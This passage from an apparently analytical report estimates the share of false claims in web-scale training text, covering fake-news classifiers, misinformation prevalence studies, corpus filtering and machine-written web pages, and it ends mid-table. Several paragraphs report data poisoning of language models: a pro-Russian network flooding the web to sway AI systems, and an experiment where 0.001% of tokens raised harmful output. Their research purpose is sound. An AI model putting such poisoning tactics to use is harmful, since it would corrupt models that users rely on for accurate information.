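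Uncheckable claims cause more uncertainty than either of these. Suppose someone samples 100 claims from the web, confirms 65, finds 3 to be false and can't check the other 32. The error rate among the 68 checked claims is 4.4%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 3% to 35%, depending on what kinds of claims the 32 are. A stranger can't check "I flew to Canberra last Tuesday", but the writer is in an excellent position to know. A rumor about a neighbor is just as hard to check and much more likely to be wrong. Personal blogs contain many claims of both kinds.

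A good audit would report all three groups separately. It would also take only one claim from each page, because claims on the same page tend to have the same author and so to be similarly reliable. With 2,000 claims and an error rate of 3%, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point, so checking the claims would be harder than collecting enough of them.

### Why fake-news classifiers can't do the count

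Researchers have trained many classifiers to recognize fake news, often with reported accuracy above 99%. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines what such classifiers learn from ISOT, one of the most widely used training sets, which combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checking organizations had flagged. ISOT labels each article by its publisher rather than by whether its claims are true, so a mistake by Reuters counts as real news and a correct football score on a flagged site counts as fake.

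Verma first tested a classifier that saw only each article's subject field, not its text. It was right every time, because the two halves of the dataset use different subject names. A classifier that saw only the text had an F1 score of 99.4%. This fell to 98.1% after Verma removed duplicate articles and the name Reuters, which appeared in 99% of the real articles. Without the thousand words most useful to the classifier, the score was still 92.6%.

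The remaining differences were in house style and had little to do with whether an article was true. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the flagged sites.

Verma trained three classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, a set of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was right as often as a rule that calls every statement real. The LIAR statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, so some of the drop may be due to the difference in length.

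But the way ISOT was put together already shows the problem. No publisher in it has both true and false articles, so a classifier can't learn from it to separate truth from origin. A stronger model doesn't fix this. DistilBERT, a small neural network, beat the simpler classifiers on ordinary ISOT articles, but when the test articles came from new subject categories, it lost more than twice as much of its ability to rank fake articles above real ones as they did. Running a classifier like this on a training corpus would mostly reproduce the site ratings and add mistakes.

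Even a classifier that did respond to truth would produce many false alarms if false claims were rare. Suppose 3% of claims are false, and the classifier is right about 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones. It would flag 7.7% of all claims, and 63% of those flags would be wrong. Someone who knew its accuracy exactly could still work out the share of claims that are false. But if they assumed it was right about 95% of true claims when the actual figure was 94%, they would estimate that share at 4.1% instead of 3%.

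Chatbots have far more factual knowledge than these classifiers, but they also need evidence. Gracia showed five of them the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, those four were right at least 99% of the time. Today's best models weren't tested and might do better without the dates and labels. Still, the wording alone doesn't show whether a law requires one year or two, so a serious automatic audit would have to look up sources for each claim.

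### Error rates by type of text

The table compares the results, and its last column converts them into rough claim error rates where possible. The encyclopedia figures for 2005 assume 100 claims per article and count every problem the reviewers found as a false claim, so they are probably too high. The range for reviewers' comments allows for some comments making several claims and others none.

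The range for blogs, forums and product pages is a guess because there is no measurement to convert. These pages usually have no editor, which should raise the error rate, but people often write about their own lives or products, which they know well.

| Type of text | What was counted | Result | Rough claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, 2025 | Facts that contradict another fact in Wikipedia | At least 3.3% | At least 1.7% |
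| Wikipedia science articles, 2005 | Errors, omissions and misleading statements | About 4 per article | Up to 4% |
| Britannica science articles, 2005 | Errors, omissions and misleading statements | About 3 per article | Up to 3% |
| Local newspaper stories, 2005 | Stories with an error, according to people in them | 61% | 2% to 5% |
| Reviewers' comments on language-processing papers | Comments with a factual error | 4.8% | 2% to 6% |
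| Reviewers' comments on natural science papers | Comments with a factual error | 2.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Claims chosen by fact-checkers | Claims rated false or misleading | More than 75% | Can't be converted |
| EU law in a legal training dataset | Known errors still uncorrected | 95.5% | Can't be converted |
| Blogs, forums and product pages | No comparable count | None | Perhaps 2% to 10% |

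## What studies of misinformation prevalence add

The share of false claims in blogs, forums and product pages is still a guess, although these make up much of a web corpus. Misinformation research covers social media as well as news, but most of its percentages describe what people see. They can't be applied directly to training text, which includes what people have written whether or not anyone has read it.

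### Shares of views and shares of text

Prevalence studies usually report an exposure share, which is the proportion of views (or viewing time) that goes to false material. This weights each page by its audience. A share of text weights pages only by length, so a page with ten million readers counts the same as an equally long page that nobody has opened.

Suppose a tiny web has 1,000 pages of equal length. Of these, 900 are accurate and get 1,000 views each. An automated network produced 99 false pages, which get 10 views each. The last page gets a million views.

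| | False share of text | False share of views |
|---|---|---|
| The viral page is false | 10.0% | 52.7% |
| The viral page is accurate | 9.9% | 0.05% |

One page changes the exposure share by a factor of about 1,000 and hardly affects the share of text. For pages of equal length, the two are related as follows:

exposure share = share of text × (average views of a false page ÷ average views of all pages)

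Converting one into the other requires the ratio in brackets, which nobody seems to have measured for ordinary web pages. Popularity has some effect on the amount of text, since other sites copy popular pages, but it affects views far more.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied vaccine-related headlines that had received 2.7 billion views on Facebook. According to MIT Sloan, headlines that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of those views, and headlines from sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1%. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that a single Chicago Tribune article, about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination, had more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined. Despite those views, it would be only one of millions of news articles in a training corpus.

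### Fake news in Americans' media diet

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, combined data from large panels of Americans whose television, computer and phone use was recorded from 2016 to 2018. They measured fake news consumption as time spent on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. This time made up 0.15% of the average adult's media use, or about 41 seconds a day.

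The 41 seconds can look negligible or substantial, depending on what they are compared with. The second and fourth percentages below are calculated from the paper's daily averages.

| Compared with | Minutes per day | Share that is fake news |
|---|---|---|
| All media, including television | 460 | 0.15% |
| All time online | 227 | 0.3% |
| All news | About 65 | 1% |
| Online news | 9.7 | 7% |

The last row is the most relevant to a training corpus, because a web crawl captures television only as transcripts, and people spend much of their time online on entertainment, social media and search. It also fits a study cited in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), which found that 490 untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election.

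Both studies judge whole sites, so their figures, like the site ratings in corpus audits, are not error rates.

Public text may be less reliable than what people read in private. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which fake-news sites received 2.5% of clicks in representative data, but 7.0% of clicks on links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. Crawlers mostly collect public pages, so estimates of exposure to misinformation based on private reading could understate its share of a training corpus.

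### Misleading posts on large platforms

The most thorough recent measurement of misinformation on social media comes from a group of European organizations led by the fact-checkers Science Feedback. The group studied six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, first in spring 2025 and again in October. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes the second round. Keyword searches on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics produced about 3.3 million posts. From these, the team drew 500 relevant posts per platform and country, weighted by views, so a post with a million views had 100 times the chance of being drawn as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then labelled the sampled posts.

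The main figure is

prevalence = misleading ÷ (misleading + credible + unverifiable),

where the unverifiable posts are mostly opinions. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, reanalysed the spring data and also calculated misleading posts as a share of all the posts in the sample, including irrelevant ones.

| Platform | Prevalence, spring 2025 | Share of all sampled posts, spring 2025 | Prevalence, October 2025 |
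|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.1% | 11.2% | 25.0% |
| Facebook | 11.9% | 7.1% | 14.9% |
| YouTube | 6.8% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| X | 8.7% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Instagram | 6.7% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| LinkedIn | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Between the two rounds, the team gained access to TikTok's and YouTube's research interfaces, so a change in how it collected posts may explain part of the rise on those platforms.

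TikTok's October figure could be very different under other definitions. Adding "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without necessarily stating anything false, raises it from 25% to 40.5%. Excluding unverifiable posts would raise it to about 44%, because fact-checkers could rate only 24% of TikTok posts as credible.

The choice of keywords matters at least as much. Half were neutral terms such as "Zelensky", and the rest were terms that often or mostly appear in misleading posts, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped any keyword in the second group whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. This is reasonable for comparing platforms, but it means the searches were partly designed to find false posts.

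Amarasinghe and colleagues tested how much the keywords matter by repeatedly drawing new lists at random from the original one, so that some keywords appeared several times and others not at all. The 95% interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5% for TikTok, and from 37.5–48.9% to 23.0–52.9% for French TikTok posts. Disagreement among fact-checkers had much less effect on the intervals' width. But every new list contained only keywords from the original, so even the wider intervals don't account for the possibility that the original list as a whole favours misleading posts.

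Weighting by views probably pushes the figures up too. On YouTube and X, accounts that repeatedly post misinformation get about five times as many views per post per follower as credible accounts. On TikTok they get about twice as many. Credible accounts offset some of this by having more followers. On YouTube, the typical credible account has 500,000 subscribers, compared with 170,000 for the typical low-credibility account.

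These rates are also hard to apply to fact tokens because false claims differ in how many fact spans they contain. Science Feedback gives "Lemon detoxifies the body" as an example of a common type of false health claim. Like the claim about reading in dim light, it has no fact span, whereas the claim that Zelensky sends 50 million dollars a month to a Saudi bank has several. If much viral misinformation resembles the lemon claim, it adds fewer disagreement tokens to a corpus than one would expect from the percentages.

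### Health misinformation by topic

Health topics make up 43% of the misleading posts in the October sample, and about 80% of those on Instagram. Health also has the most prevalence studies, but their results are hard to combine. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2021) reviewed studies from before March 2019 to find out which topics and platforms had the most misinformation, and described the size of the problem as still unknown.

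*Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, shows how widely estimates of prevalence vary. In one analysis it covers, the proportion of misleading posts ranged from 0.2% (413 of 212,846) to 28.8% (194 of 673). Averaging those two percentages gives 14.5%, but pooling the posts gives 0.3%. Another review found inaccurate or misleading information in 20% to 30% of YouTube videos about emerging infectious diseases. The same paper gives a figure of 32% for vaccines, but this is the share of studies that looked at vaccines (22 of 69), not an error rate.

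Surveys instead measure how many people report seeing misinformation. *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* (Çeleğen and Sarıöz, 2026) combined surveys that asked people whether they had come across health misinformation. The share who say yes can be very high even when false posts are rare. If one post in 1,000 is false and people see 3,000 posts each, about 95% of them will have seen at least one false post.

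### Whether prevalence is overstated

Budak and colleagues argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much misinformation people see. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. One reason for the exaggeration is that people often cite large numbers without a denominator. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Another reason is that averages don't show how concentrated exposure is. Around that election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites.

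They also acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from the United States and Western Europe.

Ecker, Tay and colleagues, in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the argument that low incidence makes misinformation a minor problem. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Jon Roozenbeek, one of Ecker's co-authors, said in an article on the Pulitzer Center's site that if misinformation means fabricated news, "you don't really see it very much". Critics of the low estimates want to include material that misleads by selection or emphasis. The Tribune story is a strong example for them because so many people saw it. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of Budak's paper, replied in the same article that calling that story misinformation isn't useful.

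Both sides can be right about exposure because they count different things. The narrower definition is better for predicting text. The Tribune's reporters presumably believed what they wrote about the doctor's death, and if it was true, the names and dates in their story are agreement tokens, whatever readers concluded about vaccines. But the argument from concentration doesn't apply to a corpus, because a page that only a small fringe reads takes up as much of it as any other page of its length.

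### Pages that hardly anyone reads

The automated network in the invented example has real counterparts. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed a group of more than 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Several groups of researchers therefore think the network's main audience is AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

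There is good evidence that some of this text gets into the raw material for training. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found pages from the network in Common Crawl and signs that language models had taken in its content (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). Its earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources, which gives the network's claims another way into a corpus.

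The network's share of the text is nevertheless tiny. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, or 36 to 60 billion a year. If the crawler had saved each of the 3.6 million articles once, they would make up 0.006% to 0.01% of a year's pages. Essential AI kept about one in ten Common Crawl documents in its corpus. Even if similar filtering had removed none of the network's articles, their share would be at most about 0.1%. Removing duplicates should lower that share, and the developers of TildeOpen remove the network's domains altogether.

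Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that when NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, they repeated its narratives in 33% of their responses. This is the best-known evidence of the network's influence, but it doesn't show that the network has much weight in training. NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots *retrieve*, meaning pages they look up when answering a question. A search for an obscure false story may return mostly pages that repeat it, so a chatbot could repeat the story even if the model never saw it in training.

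A small share of misinformation could still matter. In the poisoning experiment by Alber and colleagues, vaccine articles that made up only 0.001% of the training tokens measurably increased harmful output. The Pravda network covers many more subjects, so any single claim gets a smaller part of its text, but its central claims about Ukraine are probably common enough for a model to learn. The tokens in those claims wouldn't necessarily be disagreement tokens, since whoever invented a story may have known it was false.

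Two recent datasets cover web pages instead of social media feeds. *SWARM* (2026) collects search results for twenty Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, with a neutral and a propaganda version of each search. About 15% of the pages in the dataset came from sites on a list of Russian propaganda outlets. The rate for the whole web must be far lower, because these pages were found by searching for those narratives.

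*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) comes much closer to measuring a share of text. It matches the FineWeb corpora against a database of state media outlets and finds 118 million articles. That would be 0.5% of a collection the size of Essential AI's, which has 23.6 billion documents. The share varies widely by language and reaches 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A source that supplies little of the English text can therefore supply a large part of a model's training text in a smaller language, though these figures aren't error rates either.

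### What carries over to a training corpus

The exposure studies allow an order-of-magnitude estimate of how many claims in the corpus are deliberate or viral falsehoods. News articles make up 9.0% of WebOrganizer's corpus, and untrustworthy sites receive about 6% of visits to news sites. If those sites also supply 6% of news text, they account for roughly 0.5% of the corpus. If a fifth of their claims were false, and news contained about as many claims per page as other text, their false claims would be about 0.1% of all claims in the corpus. False health claims on blogs and propaganda from other sources might bring the total to several times that, but probably not much above 1%.

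Ordinary mistakes could easily be more common. If the other 94% of news text has the error rate of 2% to 5% estimated earlier for local newspapers, its false claims would make up between 0.2% and 0.4% of all claims. Prevalence studies would miss nearly all of these mistakes. Science Feedback counts a false claim only if it may cause public harm, which excludes errors such as a wrong opening year for a bridge, and it counts a post once however many false claims it makes. The studies therefore can't give a claim error rate for a whole corpus or replace the guess of 2% to 10% for blogs, forums and product pages.

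These studies are more useful for showing where false claims cluster. On subjects such as alternative cures and vaccines, the rate of false claims may be many times the average, and the same few claims recur, so they are shared errors that a model can learn. Suppose a model has to predict whether an author will write the true or the false version of a claim. If 3% of authors write the false version, knowing which authors they are saves 0.19 bits per claim on average. If 25% do, it saves 0.81 bits, so recognizing the kind of author saves about four times as much on such a subject.

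## How filtering, repetition and machine-written text change the mix

The error rates given so far describe text much as people published it. Before training a model, developers discard most of what a crawler collects, repeat some of the rest and add text from elsewhere, including text that other models wrote. Each of these steps can change how many claims a corpus contains and how many of them are false, even if nobody checks the claims.

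### From crawl to corpus

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives a count for every stage of its pipeline, which starts from 101 snapshots of Common Crawl made between 2013 and 2024.

| Step | Documents left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | 248.4 billion | |
| Remove exact copies within each snapshot | 168.7 billion | 32.1% |
| Remove exact copies across all snapshots | 91.7 billion | 45.6% |
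| Remove near-copies within each snapshot | 70.5 billion | 23.1% |
| Keep only English | 34.8 billion | 50.8% |
| Apply quality rules | 23.6 billion | 32.1% |

Nearly four fifths of the discarded documents were copies. To find near-copies, the pipeline reduces each page to 126 short fingerprints in 14 groups of nine, and treats two pages as copies if all nine fingerprints match in at least one group. The chance that any one fingerprint matches equals the overlap between the pages, *s*, which is the share of their short word sequences that appear in both. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

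1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴,

or 99.9% for pages that overlap by 90%, 87% at an overlap of 80%, and 44% at 70%.

Removing copies reduces how often one person's mistake appears in the corpus if other sites copied the whole page. It doesn't reduce repeats of a mistake that people retell in their own words. It can also leave in errors that someone has corrected. If a site fixes a wrong year between two snapshots, the old and new versions are no longer exact copies. The search for near-copies covers only one snapshot at a time, so both versions can stay in the corpus.

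The quality rules reject pages with fewer than 50 words, pages that repeat phrases too much, and pages where more than 60% of the words contain no letters. Pages that look like math or code are exempt from the last rule. That rule, like Blu-WERP's similar filter, probably removes pages of bare temperature readings. A fluent page that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia passes every rule.

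### What quality classifiers select for

Many developers then score each remaining page with a classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a Llama model's ratings of how educational pages are. It kept 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the full FineWeb corpus. DCLM-baseline, another widely used corpus, keeps the top 10% of documents as scored by its own classifier. That classifier learned to recognize text like that in OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers for training chatbots, and text from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

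Neither classifier tests whether a page is true. The score depends only on the words on the page, so a clear but wrong explanation of why the sky is blue can score as well as a correct one. DCLM's classifier may also favor chatbot prose, because the examples it was trained to favor included some. This hardly matters for DCLM-baseline, whose snapshots end in 2022, but it could matter a lot for anyone who uses the same classifier on newer pages.

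Classifiers of this sort can still change the error rate indirectly, by favoring some kinds of page over others.

### Filtering by timeliness and correctness

Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, tested filters with more specific aims. They started from a private web corpus that three quality classifiers had sorted into 200 groups. Developers usually train mainly on the top group, and Varshney and colleagues looked for equally useful text in the groups below it.

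They used Essential-Web's labels, including the one for technical correctness, and added their own for cultural specificity (how closely a page is tied to a particular place or culture) and timeliness (from breaking news to "completely evergreen" material such as scientific laws and how-to guides). A large model labeled 14 million pages, and smaller models learned to imitate it. The fastest of these, built for labeling the whole corpus, reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, or about 5% of its content.

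Varshney and colleagues then trained a separate set of small models on the pages with each label, using 42.8 billion tokens per model. They measured each model's loss on the answers to test questions in math, coding and general knowledge. In a second round, they tried twelve combinations of the five most promising labels.

Evergreen pages made up 32.7% of the tokens in the second-best tier (groups 191 to 199). The best combination of filters kept only evergreen pages at high-school level or above with at least intermediate reasoning. It kept just 10.3% of the tier but lowered the average loss on the test questions by 10.8%. In longer training runs, the filtered pages also beat the unfiltered top group by 13.7% on coding and 10.9% on hard math problems. They did slightly worse than the top group on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects and the only general knowledge test of the five.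 A looser filter that kept 23.3% of the tier did better on MMLU, probably because factual knowledge is spread over many kinds of page.

The next table shows how much these steps change the mix of pages. The middle column is calculated from the shares at each level of timeliness. It gives ranges because Varshney and colleagues report only combined figures for some levels. Different classifiers produced the labels for the two corpora, so small differences mean little.

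| Format | WebOrganizer's lightly filtered corpus | Second-best tier | Evergreen pages in that tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 21–22% | 25.6% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 8–9% | 19.6% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 6–9% | 16.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 6–18% | 10.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 8–23% | 0.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 2–5% | 1.7% |

Filtering by ordinary quality scores nearly eliminates personal blogs and multiplies the share of knowledge articles by about six. If these articles make fewer false claims than blogs, as seems likely, the filtering lowers the error rate without checking whether claims are true. It should also raise the number of fact tokens.

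The timeliness filter improves math scores, but it may also remove much of the text that a model can predict better by tracking the truth separately from received opinion. News reports contain many claims that nobody has made before, and a model can't predict these by repeating received opinion. Evergreen pages mostly state things that people have written many times, where the truth and received opinion rarely differ. Worked problems in tutorials and forums partly make up for the loss, because a model can often calculate their answers.

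### Why better scores don't show fewer false claims

Models trained on pages labeled "highly correct" also did better than those trained on the unfiltered tier, especially on coding, although Varshney and colleagues did not include this label in their combinations. This result does not establish that the label picks out pages with fewer false claims, or that models benefit from training on true claims, though both may be the case.

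The experiment can't show this, because nobody checked the claims. The label is a model's impression of a page, and both thoroughness and accuracy can improve it. Four of the five tests were about math or code, so a page with a clear worked solution could help even if it got unrelated facts, such as dates, wrong. A filter could improve the scores by doubling the amount of worked math, even if the claim error rate stayed at 3%. Evergreen pages also improved the scores, but that isn't evidence that old news is false.

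The correctness label overlaps very little with the other labels. Its largest overlap is with reasoning depth, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it isn't just another name for educational text. It may well detect real mistakes in algebra or code, though not wrong dates and names. Looking up a few thousand claims sampled from pages with and without the label would settle the matter.

### Repeated and added sources

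Developers can also change the mix by showing a model some sources more than once. If a source makes up a share *q* of a corpus and the model sees it *r* times while seeing everything else once, its share of training becomes

rq ÷ (1 − q + rq).

Repeating Wikipedia five times would raise its share of C4 from 0.2% to 1.0%. Varshney and colleagues tested a mix that was 75% evergreen pages. A corpus with those proportions and as large as the original tier would use each evergreen page 2.3 times and leave out most of the pages of middling timeliness.

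Repeating a source doesn't change its error rate, but it gives the source more weight and the model more chances to memorize each mistake. If a wrong year appears in only one article but a model sees that article five times, the model may learn the year almost as if several people had made the same mistake.

The largest additions are usually code, math and scientific text, which are rare on the web. Mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, and software documentation was 0.6% of WebOrganizer's corpus. Code and scientific text make up more than half of the Beam model's training text, but Olmo 3 still took about three quarters of its tokens from Common Crawl. There is no longer a typical training mix, so any estimate for "web-scale text" needs to include how much of the mix is web text.

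Adding code lowers the share of fact tokens because code contains few fact spans in the sense used here. Most of its tokens depend on what the programmer believes will work. The main exception is recorded program output.

Developers also have models rewrite web pages. For MegaMath, a collection of mathematical web text, a Llama model rewrote the best pages. In Essential AI's tests, a small model trained on the rewritten pages solved 27.3% of a set of school math problems, compared with 9.8% for one trained on the top tenth of the original collection. Some of the gain may come from an extra filter applied before the rewriting. A rewritten page keeps the original's errors unless the model happens to correct them, and the model can add new ones, such as changing 1871 to 1817.

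It is hard to find out how much machine-written text developers deliberately include in the average training mix. Most keep the composition private, and *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* notes that they are becoming less open about it. Broad categories such as "code" and "science" also don't distinguish between human and machine authors. Researchers have much better figures for the machine-written text that enters through the web.

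### How much of the web is machine-written

Four recent estimates range from 10% to 50%, largely because they count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with AI-generated or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with significant signs of AI authorship | July 2026 | 10% |
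| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mainly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

The most thorough is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through programs that detect machine-written text. Such programs make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag has to be adjusted. In the simplest case,

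true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For example, suppose a detector flags 27% of pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages and catches 72.5% of machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then (27 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on snapshots from before 2022, when chatbots had written almost nothing on the web, and adjusted the figures separately for each kind of page. Their main detector caught only 36% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so the English figures are more reliable.

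Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots and found a far lower share of machine-written text than Visokay and colleagues did. Two differences in method might explain most of the gap. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which are 42% of all captures, and they adjust for text the detector misses. They estimate that 27.6% of their English-only and bilingual pages, taken together, are machine-written. If the detector never flagged the short pages and caught 72.5% of the machine-written text on the rest, a simple count would give about 12%. This calculation ignores false alarms, and nobody has tested the explanation directly. The higher figure is more relevant to a training corpus, because short pages contain few tokens and many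 are filtered out.

The 35% figure for newer pages is also less certain than it looks. According to the methodology Pew Research Center published with the study, only 10% to 15% of pages contain a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, avoided this problem by using the earliest saved copy of each page in the Internet Archive. However, they judged each page by its longest paragraph and excluded pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words.

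*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and listicles. It averages the results of three detectors and finds that the machine-written share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages is still rising, by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because new pages can have a constant share of machine-written text and still raise the average for the whole web.

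Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine-written text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It is also most common on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses. A developer who favors pages from universities and well-known institutions will therefore get less of it.

Corpora that combine many years of crawls also contain less machine-written text. Only 12 of Essential-Web's 101 snapshots date from after ChatGPT's release. The growth rates in Visokay and colleagues' study imply that the share of English-only pages with machine-written text rose from about 3% in early 2023 to 16% in early 2025. If the newer snapshots averaged 10% and every snapshot contributed equally, only about 1% of Essential-Web's documents would contain machine-written text. At the other extreme, if web text made up 40% of a mix and came entirely from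 English pages crawled in August 2026, pages with machine-written text would supply about 13% of the mix, not counting any such text the developer added on purpose. The share of machine-written tokens would be somewhat lower, because people wrote part of the text on many of those pages.

### When the author is a model

The distinction between truth and the author's belief needs some adjustment when the author is a language model. The count only needs a substitute for belief, whether or not models have beliefs in the full sense. Once someone knows the substitute, also knowing the facts shouldn't help them predict the text. A workable choice is the answer the model gives most often when asked the same question in different ways. If a chatbot usually names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" in its text is a disagreement token.

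Models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that gives Canberra a 90% probability and Sydney 10% when naming Australia's capital will sometimes write "Sydney", even though its usual answer is right. This resembles a human slip, where the claim is false but the belief is true. When a blogger uses a chatbot to help write a sentence, the relevant belief is the blogger's if the chatbot only corrected the grammar, but if the chatbot supplied the fact and the blogger never checked it, the chatbot's usual answer matters instead.

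A chatbot writing from memory has no contact with the world except through its training text and its instructions. The chain is now

world → human beliefs → human text → model → new text,

and a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality says that later links in such a chain can't contain more information about the world than earlier ones. Machine-written text of this kind therefore adds no new evidence about when a bridge opened. It can still be useful for training, because the model may have combined scattered facts or done a calculation that the next model would otherwise have to do. A program that writes weather reports directly from instrument readings is different, because its text contains information that no person had written down.

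Models are especially likely to repeat the same error across many pages. People who get the bridge's opening year wrong often give different years, but people who ask the same chatbot tend to get the same wrong answer. Suppose the bridge opened in 1871 and 60 historians write about it independently, with 54 giving the right year and six giving six different wrong ones. Another 40 pages come from a chatbot that always gives 1873. A model that learns the frequencies will give 1871 a probability of 54% and 1873 a probability of 40%. If it gave 1871 a probability of 90% and split the rest evenly among 49 other years, it would lose 8.9 bits on every page by the chatbot. Training therefore rewards the model for learning the chatbot's mistake and for recognizing its style.

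Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were. This fits the idea that models repeat one another's claims, though pages can be similar without sharing any errors.

### Error rates in machine-written text

If chatbots were much less accurate than people, the share of false statements on the web should have risen as machine-written text spread. In monthly samples, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two (−0.19, with a 27% chance of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link). But the test was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that the fact-checking covered about 250 websites, or about eight per month. An AI model also chose which claims to check, and only clearly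 refutable ones could count as false.

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, checked machine-written training data for factual errors. Gemini 1.0 Pro had generated the data, 2,676 conversations about studying abroad, from templates. In a random sample of 40 answers, 11 contained a clear factual error (27.5%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 43%). Including less certain errors raised the total to 16 (40%). A single AI model judged the answers, using outside sources for the disputed claims, and no person verified its decisions.

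These are error rates for whole answers, so the rate per claim must be lower. If errors were independent, a 27.5% error rate for answers would mean that 1.6% of claims were wrong at 20 claims per answer, or 3.2% at ten. Both are similar to the rates for local newspapers, but the comparison is very loose, since errors probably cluster and nobody counted the claims. Gemini 1.0 Pro is also a poor guide to current models, and some of the templates made mistakes more likely by asking about courses that don't exist, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School.

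Hosen had already trained a small model on these conversations and confirmed four factual errors in its answers. A search of the training data then found a similar error for each. One training answer said that international students in Australia may become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance system, after 12 months. The trained model's answer gave the wait as six months. These students generally aren't eligible, so both answers made the same mistake with different numbers. A search for repeated sentences or matching fact spans would miss a shared error like this.

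## An estimate of the share, worked through

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how much training text depends on whether its claims are true. The closest measurement is for English Wikipedia, where Semnani and colleagues found that at least 3.3% of facts contradict another fact there. That figure doesn't show how many tokens the false statements take up or what the editors believed. The share therefore has to be calculated, and some of the inputs are guesses.

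For disagreement tokens, where the author is mistaken and the text follows the mistake, the calculation is

share of disagreement tokens = share of fact tokens × claim error rate × share of false claims that their authors believed.

The last factor removes slips and lies, which put false statements into the text even though the author knows better.

Feldman and colleagues counted fact spans across whole documents, including any opinions and instructions in them, so their count already reflects how much of the text states no facts. Multiplying by the share of web text that makes factual claims, which is perhaps a half, would adjust for this twice.

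### The inputs

These are the inputs for filtered web text:

| Input | Working figure | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
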